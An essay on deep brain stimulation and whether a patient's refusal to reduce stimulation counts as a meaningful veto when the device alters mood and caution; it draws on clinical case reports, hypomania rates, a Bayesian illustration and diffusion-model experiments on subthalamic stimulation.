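# Whether a user's veto is meaningful when a device alters the user's judgment

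## Brain stimulation and the conditions of a meaningful veto

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment, mostly for movement disorders, in which implanted electrodes deliver small electrical pulses to a structure deep in the brain. In some patients the current also lifts mood and weakens caution. Suppose a patient with Parkinson's disease moves freely for the first time in years, but sleeps four hours a night and has started to gamble. The clinician thinks the current is too strong and offers to turn it down. The patient feels wonderful and refuses. The refusal may be sound, since nobody else knows what it is like for the patient to live with the device. But the current is acting on the brain the patient uses to judge it. If it has removed the worry that would have led the patient to accept the offer, it is unclear how much the refusal should count and whom it should bind.

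### The device and the people who adjust it

A DBS system consists of leads with several electrode contacts, a wire under the skin and a battery-powered pulse generator in the chest. A setting specifies which contacts are active and the strength, frequency and width of the pulses. Clinicians find a good setting largely by trial and error. In Parkinson's disease, according to *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, they test one contact after another, usually keeping the pulses at 60 microseconds and 130 per second while raising the strength in steps of half a volt or half a milliamp. They look for the lowest strength that brings a benefit and the lowest that causes an unwanted effect, then choose a strength between the two. Muscle stiffness usually eases within seconds, so a clinician can check it by bending the patient's wrist, but there is no such quick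 physical test for judgment.

Patients can usually do little more than switch the stimulation on or off. According to *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), the clinical team usually programs the device and relies on what the patient reports at appointments. The researchers interviewed people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again three and six months after it. The wish for control shrank over that time, although they had expected it to grow. Among the 39 patients whose interviews they analysed, the share who spoke of wanting primary control over the stimulator fell from 48.7% before surgery to 30.8% at six months, while the share who spoke of wanting no control rose from 53.8% to 76.9%. (One patient could voice both.) People who leave the programming to the clinic act on their device mainly by talking to a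 clinician, so their influence over it depends heavily on how far the clinician can rely on what they say.

Doctors have used DBS most often for Parkinson's disease. Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* that the drugs for the disease lose effect over time and can cause involuntary movements, psychosis and compulsive behaviour. A common target for stimulation is the subthalamic nucleus (STN), a small structure with motor, associative and limbic parts. The limbic part is involved in emotion and motivation, and it is so close to the motor part that current meant to treat movement problems can reach it.

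In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition of intrusive thoughts and repetitive acts, DBS is for patients whom other treatments have failed. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed this use in 2009 under a humanitarian exemption, and Mandarelli and colleagues cite response rates of up to 60%. The evidence for depression is weaker. One randomised trial found no significant advantage of real over sham stimulation, although studies without a control group had looked encouraging. In *Emory joins national study investigating deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Emory University (2025) announced that it was joining another randomised trial, at 25 sites, and noted that the device was not yet approved for this use. In both conditions, the treatment is partly meant to change how the patient feels, so when a patient's mood is much brighter, the clinician has to decide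 whether the treatment is working or has gone too far.

### Hypomania, and why a patient might resist the remedy

Hypomania is a milder form of mania, with an elevated or irritable mood, more energy, less caution and often little insight. People in this state talk more, sleep less, and may become overfamiliar or have a stronger sex drive. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* gives an estimated rate of 4% for stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus (STN). Some small OCD studies report far higher rates. The systematic review *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* lists one study with hypomania in three of eight patients and another with episodes in two of four. The onset can be abrupt. Among the Parkinson's patients in *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*,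 euphoria, expansive laughter and racing ideas appeared within a minute of stimulation, though the investigators counted brief episodes that would not meet the usual duration requirement.

The remedy is often simple. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* describes several studies in which clinicians lowered the strength or frequency of the pulses, or moved the current to a contact higher in the nucleus. Two of the ten OCD patients in *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder* became hypomanic while clinicians were adjusting their devices. Both were inpatients, staff noticed quickly, and the symptoms vanished once they reduced or stopped the stimulation. An outpatient who feels very good has less reason to call the clinic or to welcome the remedy it offers.

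Patients may also resist a change in settings for reasons other than elation. One patient in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* lost his irritability and hypomania when his clinicians changed the configuration of contacts, but he found the new setting less effective against his OCD. A patient like him who asks to keep the old setting may be weighing better relief from OCD against irritability and hypomania. In Parkinson's disease, the benefit at risk is movement. The clinician cannot tell from the request alone whether a patient has made this comparison or no longer sees anything to compare.

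### Refusing a reduction, asking for more, ordering a stop

A veto is a user's decision that blocks or stops something. A patient who refuses a reduction in stimulation blocks a change of setting. Nobody has to do anything for the refusal to succeed, and it preserves the influence the patient was under when refusing.

A patient who asks for more current is making a request, which someone with access to the programming has to agree to and carry out. A clinician who thinks a higher setting is unsafe can decline without overriding a veto, because the right to block a change does not include the right to obtain one. Requests and vetoes are easy to confuse because the same elated patient may ask for an increase and refuse a reduction in one appointment, and give the same reason for both.

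Patients who order a stop veto the stimulation itself, and most can do this with their own on/off control. Stopping also takes them out of the state in which they decided. The effects fade over a washout period that can last up to a few hours, according to Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*. Patients can then reconsider and switch the device back on. A patient who wrongly refuses a reduction doesn't get this chance, because the stimulation continues unchanged.

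Stopping stimulation can still harm the patient. Tremor and stiffness return, and a patient with a psychiatric disorder may fall back into severe distress. Stimulation can also lower mood, and a patient might then order a stop for reasons as suspect as those of the elated patient who refuses a reduction. Switching the device off also does not undo the surgery, which is not easily reversible, as Richter (2026) points out in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*.

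### Four conditions

A veto might have to meet four conditions before it deserved to be called meaningful:

1. It takes effect.
2. The person has decision-making capacity.
3. The wish is the person's own.
4. The person would decide differently if the setting were harmful.

Whether a veto takes effect is the easiest of these conditions to establish. If the clinician notes the refusal but lowers the current anyway, the patient has only expressed an opinion.

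Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate that decision. Mandarelli and colleagues name mania and psychosis among the symptoms associated with its loss. Hypomania is milder, and a cheerful, talkative patient may correctly describe the dangers of a high stimulation setting but dismiss them. Meier and D’Sa call it a supra-threshold effect when stimulation changes what a patient chooses but the patient still has capacity. Finding that a patient has capacity therefore does not show how much the device has influenced the choice.

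Theories differ on what makes a wish one's own. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* adopts a model on which people rationally endorse a desire if they hold on to it because they believe its object is valuable. This excludes a bare craving, but it may not exclude the wish of an elated patient, who can sincerely believe that the elation is valuable and may believe it because of the stimulation. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, defend an account that looks at a person's values across time, so an observer can compare the present wish with those values. Whether a wish depends on the device is too crude a test of whose wish it is. Scientific American's *Smart Brain-Zapping Implants Could Revolutionize Parkinson’s Treatment* mentions a man with OCD who loved Johnny Cash's music when his stimulator was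 on and had no interest in it when it was off, yet few people would stop him from buying the records.

The last condition is that the patient's answer must depend on the state of the device. If a patient would have said "keep it" about any setting, the clinician learns nothing about the current one from that answer. A patient may not meet this condition even with full capacity and a wish consistent with those they have held all their life. The condition also requires a standard of harm independent of the patient's present opinion, such as lost savings or a car accident, because otherwise a contented patient could never be wrong.

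### How much an observer learns from "keep it"

The loss of information can be put in numbers. The ones here are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose that a setting is good with probability 0.7 and harmful with probability 0.3, and that a patient with unaltered judgment says "keep it" 90% of the time when the setting is good and 20% of the time when it is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the setting is good, given that the patient says "keep it", is

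(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91.

Now let stimulation raise the 20% to 85% and leave everything else alone. The probability becomes

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.63 / 0.885 ≈ 0.71.

Before the patient spoke it was 0.70.

| Illustrative figures | Judgment unaltered | Judgment altered by stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Says "keep it" when the setting is good | 90% | 90% |
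| Says "keep it" when the setting is harmful | 20% | 85% |
| Setting is good, given "keep it" | 91% | 71% |
| Setting is good, given "turn it down" | 23% | 61% |
| Objections per 30 harmful settings | 24 | 4 or 5 |

The ratio between the first two rows measures how informative "keep it" is. With unaltered judgment, a patient is 4.5 times as likely to say it about a good setting as about a harmful one. With altered judgment, the patient is only 1.06 times as likely, and at a ratio of 1 the answer would carry no information. "Turn it down" keeps slightly more of its value as evidence, because a patient with altered judgment is still 1.5 times as likely to say it about a harmful setting as about a good one.

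An observer who does not know that stimulation has altered the patient's judgment will go on believing the 91%. This is an easy mistake, because the patient may have been a reliable reporter for years and may still be one about other things. An elated patient can notice slurred speech or a pulling muscle about as well as anyone. The problem is worst when the harm is the mood change itself, because the stimulation then both causes the harm and makes the patient less able to notice it. Unreliable answers therefore cluster among the patients whose settings most need correcting, so a low average rate of hypomania offers limited reassurance.

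### A veto as evidence and as a right

A refusal that moves the probability from 70% to 71% can be set aside on that basis only if the reason to respect refusals is that they are informative. Dworkin (1986) calls this the evidentiary view in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, an essay on the rights of people with dementia. On this view, others should respect people's decisions, even imprudent ones, because people generally know their own interests best. The view concerns a general practice, so one bad decision does not refute it. But it would not cover a recognisable class of people who do not know their own interests, and patients with stimulation-induced hypomania might be such a class.

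Dworkin thinks the evidentiary view is mistaken. Many smokers agree that smoking is bad for them, but other people still leave them free to smoke. Someone may refuse a treatment so that a person who needs it more can have it. Such choices deserve respect even though they don't show what is best for the chooser. Dworkin prefers an integrity view, on which autonomy protects people's capacity to shape their lives according to their own values.

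Ordinary clinical practice supports the same conclusion. A deferential patient who agrees with whatever the programmer has chosen also says "keep it" to good and harmful settings alike, yet no one would take away that patient's right to refuse a change. The right therefore cannot generally depend on whether a patient's answers differ between good and harmful settings, though this may affect how much those answers count as evidence about a setting.

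Under English law and British professional guidance, as Meier and D'Sa describe them, clinicians may inform, discuss and recommend, but they cannot insist that a patient with capacity accept a change of setting. The integrity view is more restrictive in one respect. Dworkin ties the right to a general capacity to live by a coherent scheme of values, and he allows that the right may lapse when someone's choices break radically with their earlier values. Stimulation could then undermine the right as well, but by changing the patient's character rather than by making the answers uninformative.

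When a patient who lacks capacity complains that a setting feels wrong, the complaint is still evidence, perhaps good evidence, though it may not bind anyone. A clinician who leaves the current unchanged because a competent patient has refused a reduction should not record the refusal as proof that the setting suits the patient. On the illustrative figures, there is still a 29% chance that the setting is doing harm, so the clinician has good reason to keep looking for signs of it.

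## Patients who refused less stimulation or asked for more

A man in Brisbane, Australia, resisted changes to his stimulator while mildly elated, and months later refused one while manic. His clinicians describe his case in *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*. He was a 64-year-old factory supervisor who had had Parkinson's disease for five years and had a history of mild to moderate depression. Drugs eased his stiffness and tremor but made him too nauseous to keep taking them. Surgeons placed electrodes in the STN on both sides, and his movement improved greatly. His score on a standard motor examination, where higher is worse, fell from 47 without medication to 12 with stimulation.

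### The Brisbane patient's two refusals

His depression and anxiety lifted as soon as the stimulation began. A psychiatrist who saw him at each scheduled visit found him slightly elated and talkative. He denied any new impulsive or addictive habits, but admitted that he now spoke more aggressively and found it hard to control his words. He and his wife strongly resisted further adjustments. He said he was "deadly worried" about becoming depressed and anxious again, and doubted he could pull himself out a second time. His wife remembered him lying in bed or sitting in front of the television all day, whereas now he was out fishing or with friends.

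Several things support his refusal to change the setting. He gave a reason from his own history and could name a drawback of the setting he wanted to keep. His wife, whose brain was not being stimulated, agreed with him. People had known him as gregarious before the illness, so some of what she welcomed may have been a return to how he used to be.

The stimulation may still have produced the contentment he was defending. His clinicians later modelled the spread of current from each contact on the right electrode. They estimated that current from the contact he was using at the time covered about 85% of the limbic part of the nucleus and only 13% of the motor part. They call such modelling preliminary, and it concerns one patient. But a man with recurrent depression had good reason to want to keep that mood, even if the stimulation caused it.

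Nine months after surgery, clinicians activated a second contact on the right electrode to treat the remaining symptoms on his left side. The case report mentions no objection from him, and his mental state did not change immediately. A week after he left hospital, his family called to say he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. He refused to come back for an adjustment. Police then stopped him for dangerous driving, and an emergency psychiatric assessment found severe mania. He believed his DBS clinicians were conspiring with senior police officers to damage his reputation. He thought his wife was part of the plot and threatened to kill her.

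He again blocked a change of setting by staying away, since nobody could reprogram the device without him. The clinicians recorded no reason for this refusal. If he already believed that they were plotting against him, he was not comparing settings, and his refusal was not evidence of which was better. His wife had helped him defend the setting months earlier, but now the family was calling the clinic for help.

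Clinicians switched the device off. His tremor and stiffness came back immediately, but the mania continued. He spent six weeks as an involuntary patient in a psychiatric ward, on lithium and an antipsychotic. The clinicians could not count on his judgment returning after stimulation stopped, as it usually does, and they knew of no earlier report of mania lasting so long without stimulation. Because he was taking two drugs by then, no one can know what ended the episode.

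After his discharge, he and his family asked the clinicians to turn the device on again. He was unstimulated when he asked, as was a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease whose case raises questions about capacity. The clinicians agreed and gradually returned him to his earlier level of stimulation. His good mood came back without the mania. He never accepted that stimulation had caused the episode, or that he had been psychiatrically ill.

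The outcome lends some support to his early refusal, because he could tolerate the level of stimulation he had defended. But he was now taking lithium, and his clinicians suspect that the mild elation of the first nine months was already a weaker form of the same disturbance. His request to restart is also hard to judge. He wanted stimulation whether the device was on or off, which looks like a stable preference, but he did not understand the worst thing the treatment had done to him.

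### A request for a little more happiness

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old man in Tübingen, Germany, with severe OCD and generalised anxiety, who asked for more current than he had accepted the day before. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system. When his stimulator needed a new battery, the hospital called in the neurologist Matthis Synofzik to find the best setting. Synofzik tried strengths from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his well-being, anxiety and inner tension on a scale from 1 to 10.

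| Strength | Well-being | Anxiety | The patient's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 | Little effect |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | Slightly better |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal | Agreed to this setting |
| 4 volts | 10 | None | Compared it to being high on drugs |
| 5 volts | Ecstasy, almost out of control | 7 | "fantastic but a bit too much" |

He clearly would not have approved of every setting. His ratings rose and fell with the voltage, and at 5 volts he objected without anyone persuading him. But he noticed discomfort, and at 4 volts he felt none. If that setting was harmful, the harm would have had to show up in his sleep, spending or relationships over the following weeks, so a few minutes of ratings in a clinic could not reveal it.

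The two men settled on 3 volts, which would also make the battery last longer. The next day, before going home, the patient asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik declined the request.

Unlike a patient who is elated while deciding, he made the request at 3 volts, when his mood was close to normal. But he remembered being at 4 volts, and letting the stimulation wash out would not have removed that memory. A clinician who checked only whether the stimulation was lifting his mood at the time of the request would have found nothing wrong.

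Synofzik told the patient that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for natural changes of mood. In a 2012 article, he and two colleagues argued that doctors have no obligation to exceed established therapeutic levels because a patient wants it, and pointed out that patients do not choose their heart pacemaker settings. An article in Nautilus counters that few lay people understand heart rhythms, while everyone is an expert on their own mood. This is a good objection about how a setting feels, but a weaker one about the effects of living at 4 volts for months, which the patient had never done.

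Synofzik and his colleagues worried that making someone happier with an electrode had no proven lasting benefit and was expensive, but they did not think it inherently wrong. The patient eventually gave in and agreed to regular check-ups, but he soon stopped coming. He may have found a more willing doctor. Synofzik kept control of the setting that day by declining the request, but the clinic then lost the chance to see how the patient was doing.

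### Happier, with the same compulsions

The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described a harder case in a newspaper interview. Soon after surgery, a young woman with OCD became very happy on one setting, although her compulsions were no better. She asked him to keep that setting because she finally felt well. Denys replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the device off.

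She phrased it as a request, but she was refusing a change of setting, and Denys made the change anyway. If this description is right, he needed a strong justification for going ahead, such as a finding that she lacked decision-making capacity. Nothing in his account suggests that he made such a finding.

Another reading is that she was asking a doctor to continue a treatment that had so far failed. The team was still looking for a setting that would treat her OCD, and DBS for psychiatric illness was experimental. On this reading, Denys could decline on ordinary professional grounds, as Synofzik did.

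Both descriptions are partly right, because an implanted device keeps running until someone intervenes. Leaving it on would have taken no effort from Denys that day, but he would have remained responsible for its effects for as long as she was his patient. Denys should probably have treated her words as a refusal for the time being, assessed her capacity, and kept looking for a setting that also helped with the compulsions. Whether the wish was her own is a separate question. The device's purpose also matters, because the same change in mood might have counted as a success if she had received it for depression.

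Clinicians can sometimes control a patient's mood without giving up the benefit of the treatment. The man in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* who found his new setting less effective eventually went back to the earlier type of configuration and stayed free of hypomania. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* describes mood-stabilising drugs as an option in Parkinson's disease when clinicians want to preserve the benefit for movement. A patient who refuses a reduction in stimulation might accept one of these alternatives.

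### A patient with her own dial

A patient who controls the strength of the current can increase it without a doctor's agreement. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, describe a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. She had received it for chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. According to a passage from their article quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, often tampered with the device to get more stimulation, and continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

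At times the patient begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. When she turned up the dial herself, she was neither vetoing nor requesting anything, because nobody else had a say. Her plea to limit her access was the closest she came to a veto, although she wanted someone else to enforce it. Her demand to have the stimulator back was a request only because another person was then holding it.

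During the breaks she could reconsider without the current, and each time she wanted it again. It is hard to know how much this should count against her earlier plea. She had chronic pain, so a break may have brought back the pain the electrode was meant to treat, and her demand may have been partly reasonable. But her judgment during stimulation was not intact. Portenoy and colleagues tested her and found that her verbal abilities got worse while her visuospatial abilities improved. They concluded that the case established a potential for addiction to DBS. One case can establish that potential, but it can't show how many patients would do the same if they had their own dial.

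Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who discovered that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a morphine-like sensation, which he came to enjoy. He was not objecting to the stimulation when he turned it off, so a log showing that a patient keeps stopping treatment is not always a record of vetoes.

Some clinics now let patients adjust their own stimulation within limits. In the clinic described in *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease, Deep Brain Stimulation*, most patients can raise the strength by 0.1 to 0.2 volts a day for stiffness, slowness or tremor, within a range set by the programmer. They can lower it as much as they need to if it causes problems. Patients can therefore reduce stimulation quickly but increase it only slowly. This protects them only partially, because a patient can still raise the strength over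 a week or two without noticing a change in mood.

### How often stimulation raises mood

*Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (2021) reviewed the charts of 82 patients with DBS and found elevated mood caused by stimulation in nine (11%). It began during or shortly after a change in programming, typically when clinicians used the lower contacts, and lasted from minutes to months. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease, Deep Brain Stimulation* cites a systematic review of 1,398 patients that found hypomania in 4%. The chart review's rate may be higher because it used a wider definition, which included elevated and irritable states that rarely met the formal criteria for hypomania or mania.

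Two men in the chart review changed the strength of their own stimulation. A 47-year-old used to turn it up before exercise, which made him impulsive, irritable and fast-talking for 10 or 15 minutes. He then turned it down himself and the symptoms stopped. A 73-year-old had spent 10 to 12 hours a day reading about Parkinson's disease online, convinced that he was going to solve it. His clinicians reduced the current, which settled his mood but left his movement poorly controlled. He raised it on his own and became talkative and driven again. Returning to the lower strength ended these symptoms permanently. So a raised mood does not always prevent a patient from turning the current down, and a patient who turns it up may want to move better.

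The rates are less certain for stimulation of the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, a target for OCD and depression. *Predictors of Hypomania During Ventral Capsule/Ventral Striatum Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 20 patients with major depression at one hospital, six of whom also had OCD. Nine (45%) had hypomania at some point, compared with one of 26 in the largest earlier series. The researchers counted every episode that a clinician had described as hypomanic, while other studies may have reported only severe ones. Their programming rules also favoured contacts that lifted mood, and with so few patients the difference could be chance.

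The nine patients had 12 episodes in 428 visits, or about one in every 36 visits. A clinician could therefore hold weeks of appointments without seeing hypomania, even though nearly half of these patients had it at least once over the years.

The researchers then looked for warning signs. They used logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of hypomania at a visit is a weighted sum of the predictors:

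ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of hypomania, and a predictor with weight b multiplies the odds by e^b. In the best model, monopolar stimulation on the right side had a weight of 1.56, so it multiplied the odds by about 4.8. In this mode, the casing of the pulse generator serves as the second pole, and the current spreads more widely. Men's odds of hypomania were about a fifth of women's. Using the deepest contact on the right was associated with about one-eighteenth the odds.

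These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of right monopolar stimulation, calculated from the standard error, runs from about 1.3 to 18. Models based on the patients' characteristics did worse. One appeared to separate patients with and without hypomania almost perfectly, but its standard errors were above 10,000, so its weights could not be estimated from the data. Neither a personal history of hypomania nor a family history of bipolar disorder explained much. The researchers had expected the risk to fall once a setting had been constant for four weeks, but they found no sign of this. They want others to test the predictors on new patients before anyone relies on them.

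In the Parkinson's chart review, by contrast, psychiatric history seemed to matter, though the comparison rests on only four patients. All four became elated at very low stimulation strengths, around 1 volt or 1 milliamp, and all had risk factors such as a past impulse-control or substance use disorder. Neither study justifies watching only the patients who look vulnerable and taking everyone else's contentment at face value.

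Patients who already have bipolar disorder are an obvious group to worry about, but the studies are very small and their results inconsistent. *Long‐Term Efficacy and Resting‐State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Changes*, a 2025 report on one such patient, cites three studies with a total of nine patients, one of whom became hypomanic. It also cites a study of capsule stimulation in which four of five patients had brief hypomanic episodes that ended after changes to the settings and drugs. Scores on a standard mania scale did not change significantly in that study, so a clinic that relied on the scale alone might have missed the episodes.

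### What the published cases leave out

None of these rates measures how often elated patients refuse a reduction. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 patients with Parkinson's disease (11%) develop elevated mood, and that clinicians offer all of them less current. There would be five or six refusals if 5% refuse and 55 if half do, and a handful of published cases is compatible with either figure. Doctors have little reason to write a case report about a patient who agrees and feels normal an hour later, so a clinic would have to record every offer of a reduction and every answer to find the refusal rate.

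Some indirect evidence suggests that most patients eventually let someone adjust the device, but it comes from a sample that was bound to make acceptance look common. From a group of 91 patients, the Brisbane clinicians interviewed ten who had mood or behaviour changes after DBS, along with their spouses. In eight of the ten, the problems went away after a change of setting. One woman needed surgery to move an electrode, and the tenth patient was the man who had become manic. The clinicians normally attributed changes to stimulation only if they cleared up promptly after an adjustment, and a patient who kept refusing adjustments could hardly have met that test.

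One of the eight had become crude and irritable, started betting on sports and bought a sports car in an online auction. He recovered after clinicians moved the stimulation to a higher contact. In an interview afterwards, he attributed his urges to boredom and his own free will, and said that his brain was more active and that he wanted it no other way. He still opposed any reduction in stimulation, warning "woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down".

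Case reports also depend on who observed the patient and what they noticed. The husband of the woman who needed more surgery said that she still believed she had been fine, and that a video of herself would have surprised her. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) includes a video of the patient it describes. Without a recording, a reader usually has only the clinician's word for how the patient behaved. That clinician may also have given the advice the patient rejected, and may have recorded the refusal without asking why.

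It can also be wrong to blame the device. The 66-year-old man with Parkinson's disease in *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease, Deep Brain Stimulation* had two episodes of anger. In the first, he crushed his glasses and cut his face about five months after his stimulator was programmed. Clinicians moved the current on the left side to a higher contact, and two days later he said that the anger had gone. They had also made the pulses longer and more frequent to protect his movement, which raised the total energy delivered. He needed the current in a different place, so simply offering him less stimulation would have misdescribed the remedy.

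A year later he became paranoid and reckless, and swung his cane at his daughter while she was driving along a cliff road. No recent change in the device's settings could explain this, and he began to improve before anyone adjusted it. His doctors attributed the episode to the loss of his job, a lawsuit against his employer, quarrels with his wife, heavy drinking and some cognitive decline. If he had refused a reduction in stimulation during those weeks, others could easily have dismissed his refusal as an effect of the stimulator, and they would probably have been wrong.

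## How subthalamic stimulation changes decisions under conflict

Case reports cannot establish whether stimulation caused a particular refusal, because nobody can repeat those weeks with the device off. In a laboratory, researchers can give the same patient the same kind of choice with stimulation on and off. Many of these experiments test the theory that the STN makes people wait when a choice is difficult, and that stimulation removes some of this caution.

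### The decision threshold and the diffusion model

In many models of choice, a person gathers evidence for each option and commits once the total reaches a decision threshold. A low threshold gives quick answers with more mistakes. According to the theory, the frontal cortex detects conflict between two options and signals the subthalamic nucleus (STN) through a fast connection called the hyperdirect pathway. The nucleus then briefly holds back movement, which raises the threshold and leaves more time for evidence to arrive. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024) explain in *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* that therapeutic stimulation seems to weaken the cortex's influence on the nucleus. A patient under stimulation might therefore know the same facts and want the same things as before, yet commit sooner.

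The drift diffusion model puts this into numbers. The evidence starts at zero and moves towards the correct option at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s pushes it up and down. The person chooses the correct option if the total reaches an upper bound at +b, and the wrong one if it reaches a lower bound at −b. Two formulas follow:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2vb/s²))

mean decision time = (b/v) · tanh(vb/s²)

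The values below set the noise s to 1 and measure time in arbitrary units.

| Drift v | Bound b | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12% | 3.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 0.48 |

Halving the bound from 1 to 0.5 more than doubles the errors and cuts the time by over two thirds. Halving the drift instead is a simple way to represent a difficult choice, since the evidence then favours the correct option less strongly. To keep errors at 12% on this harder choice, a person has to double the bound, which takes four times as long. Someone who can't raise the bound will answer much sooner and be wrong 27% of the time.

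The model also helps distinguish hasty decisions from other causes of quick responses. If stimulation made people better at taking in evidence, the drift would rise and they would become both faster and more accurate, as in the last row. If it only sped up their movements, they would respond sooner without making more mistakes. The model would show this as a shorter non-decision time, a third quantity that covers seeing the stimulus and carrying out the movement. The distinction matters in Parkinson's disease because the treatment is meant to make patients move faster.

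### Two good options, or too little time

Michael Frank and colleagues published an early test of the theory in 2007. Their patients chose between options they had learned to associate with different chances of reward. Conflict was high when both options had usually led to a reward. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease* (Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues, 2018), patients slowed down on these pairs when their stimulation was off, as did healthy people and patients without implants. With stimulation on, the implanted patients did not slow down. They were taking relatively low doses of medication, which may have enlarged the effect.

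Cavanagh and colleagues used the same task in 2011 while recording brain activity from the scalp. On high-conflict trials, a slow rhythm called theta normally increases over the middle of the frontal cortex, and the decision threshold rises with it. With stimulation on, the threshold fell as theta increased. A patient choosing between a setting that feels wonderful and one that allows a full night's sleep faces a similar conflict, since both have benefits. But Frank's patients chose within seconds, between options with a known record of rewards.

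Time pressure may have the same effect without any conflict. In *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016) tested 12 patients with Parkinson's disease and 12 healthy people of similar age. Participants watched a cloud of 120 dots, half of them moving together and half at random, and pressed a button to show whether the cloud was going left or right. Before each trial, they saw a one-word instruction to be either fast or accurate. The patients did the task once with stimulation on and once with it off.

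| Instruction | Patients, stimulation on | Patients, stimulation off | Healthy people, two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be fast | 485 ms, 11.9% errors | 671 ms, 7.8% errors | 402 and 405 ms, 6.7% and 4.3% errors |
| Be accurate | 602 ms, 3.6% errors | 705 ms, 4.5% errors | 463 and 462 ms, 2.6% and 2.5% errors |

When told to be fast, patients answered 185 milliseconds sooner with stimulation and made about four more mistakes per hundred trials. Pote and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to these data and found that stimulation lowered the threshold, but only when patients were told to be fast. The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on speed. In a follow-up test that pooled patients and healthy people, the rise in errors under time pressure was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

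Some of the extra speed came from better movement, since stimulation also shortened non-decision time. When told to be fast, patients sped up by only 35 milliseconds with stimulation off, compared with well over 100 with it on and about 60 in healthy people. Part of the apparent loss of caution may therefore be a regained ability to speed up on request. Green and colleagues had used a harder version of the dots task and found the main effect of stimulation when patients were told to be accurate. Both results fit a lower threshold, but they differ on when it appears.

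### Stimulation in short bursts

Comparing a patient on and off stimulation has a general weakness, because tremor and stiffness return when the device is off, and feeling ill may by itself change how the patient performs. Herz and colleagues think this may help explain why studies disagree about whether stimulation improves, worsens or does not affect the ability to stop a movement already under way.

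Two experiments used short bursts of current, which let researchers compare trials within one session, before the patient's condition had time to change. In the first, stimulation switched on whenever a certain rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus became strong, so at any given moment it was on in somewhat under half of the trials. Patients normally raised their decision threshold when the dots were hard to read. They failed to do so if current arrived between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared, but current at other times did not have this effect.

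The second experiment timed the bursts independently of brain activity, in case the rhythm itself had caused the result. Patients again had trouble slowing down when accuracy mattered. This time stimulation had its effect around the moment the dots appeared, and only when the current was on the side of the brain opposite the responding hand. These experiments give the best evidence that stimulation itself makes patients commit faster. They also show how brief the disturbance can be, which makes it harder to extend the findings to a decision that a patient thinks over at home.

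### A slow task, and a task with bursts of clicks

Leimbach and colleagues used a task without conflict, time pressure or reward. They tested 13 patients with Parkinson's disease, 11 healthy people of similar age and 12 younger ones. Participants saw a series of pictures of a mouse facing left or right and had to predict which way it would run. Each picture showed the correct direction with probability 0.7, and participants could look at as many as they liked. The patients did the task at three speeds, with a new picture every 200, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds.

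Stimulation had no detectable effect on accuracy, response time or the slope of the threshold, meaning how much less evidence a person demands as a trial goes on. The data were about four times as probable if the slopes with and without stimulation were equal as if they differed. The researchers did not directly test the threshold's height, but a much lower threshold should have produced quicker and less accurate answers.

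This null result is encouraging for a patient who can take time over a decision, but it is hard to know which feature of the task explains it. The patients were on normal doses of medication, and they did both conditions in one session, so tiredness or leftover effects of stimulation could have blurred the comparison. Some may have adopted a fixed strategy, such as always answering after three pictures. Leimbach and colleagues recommend repeating an earlier experiment that did find an effect, then changing one feature at a time.

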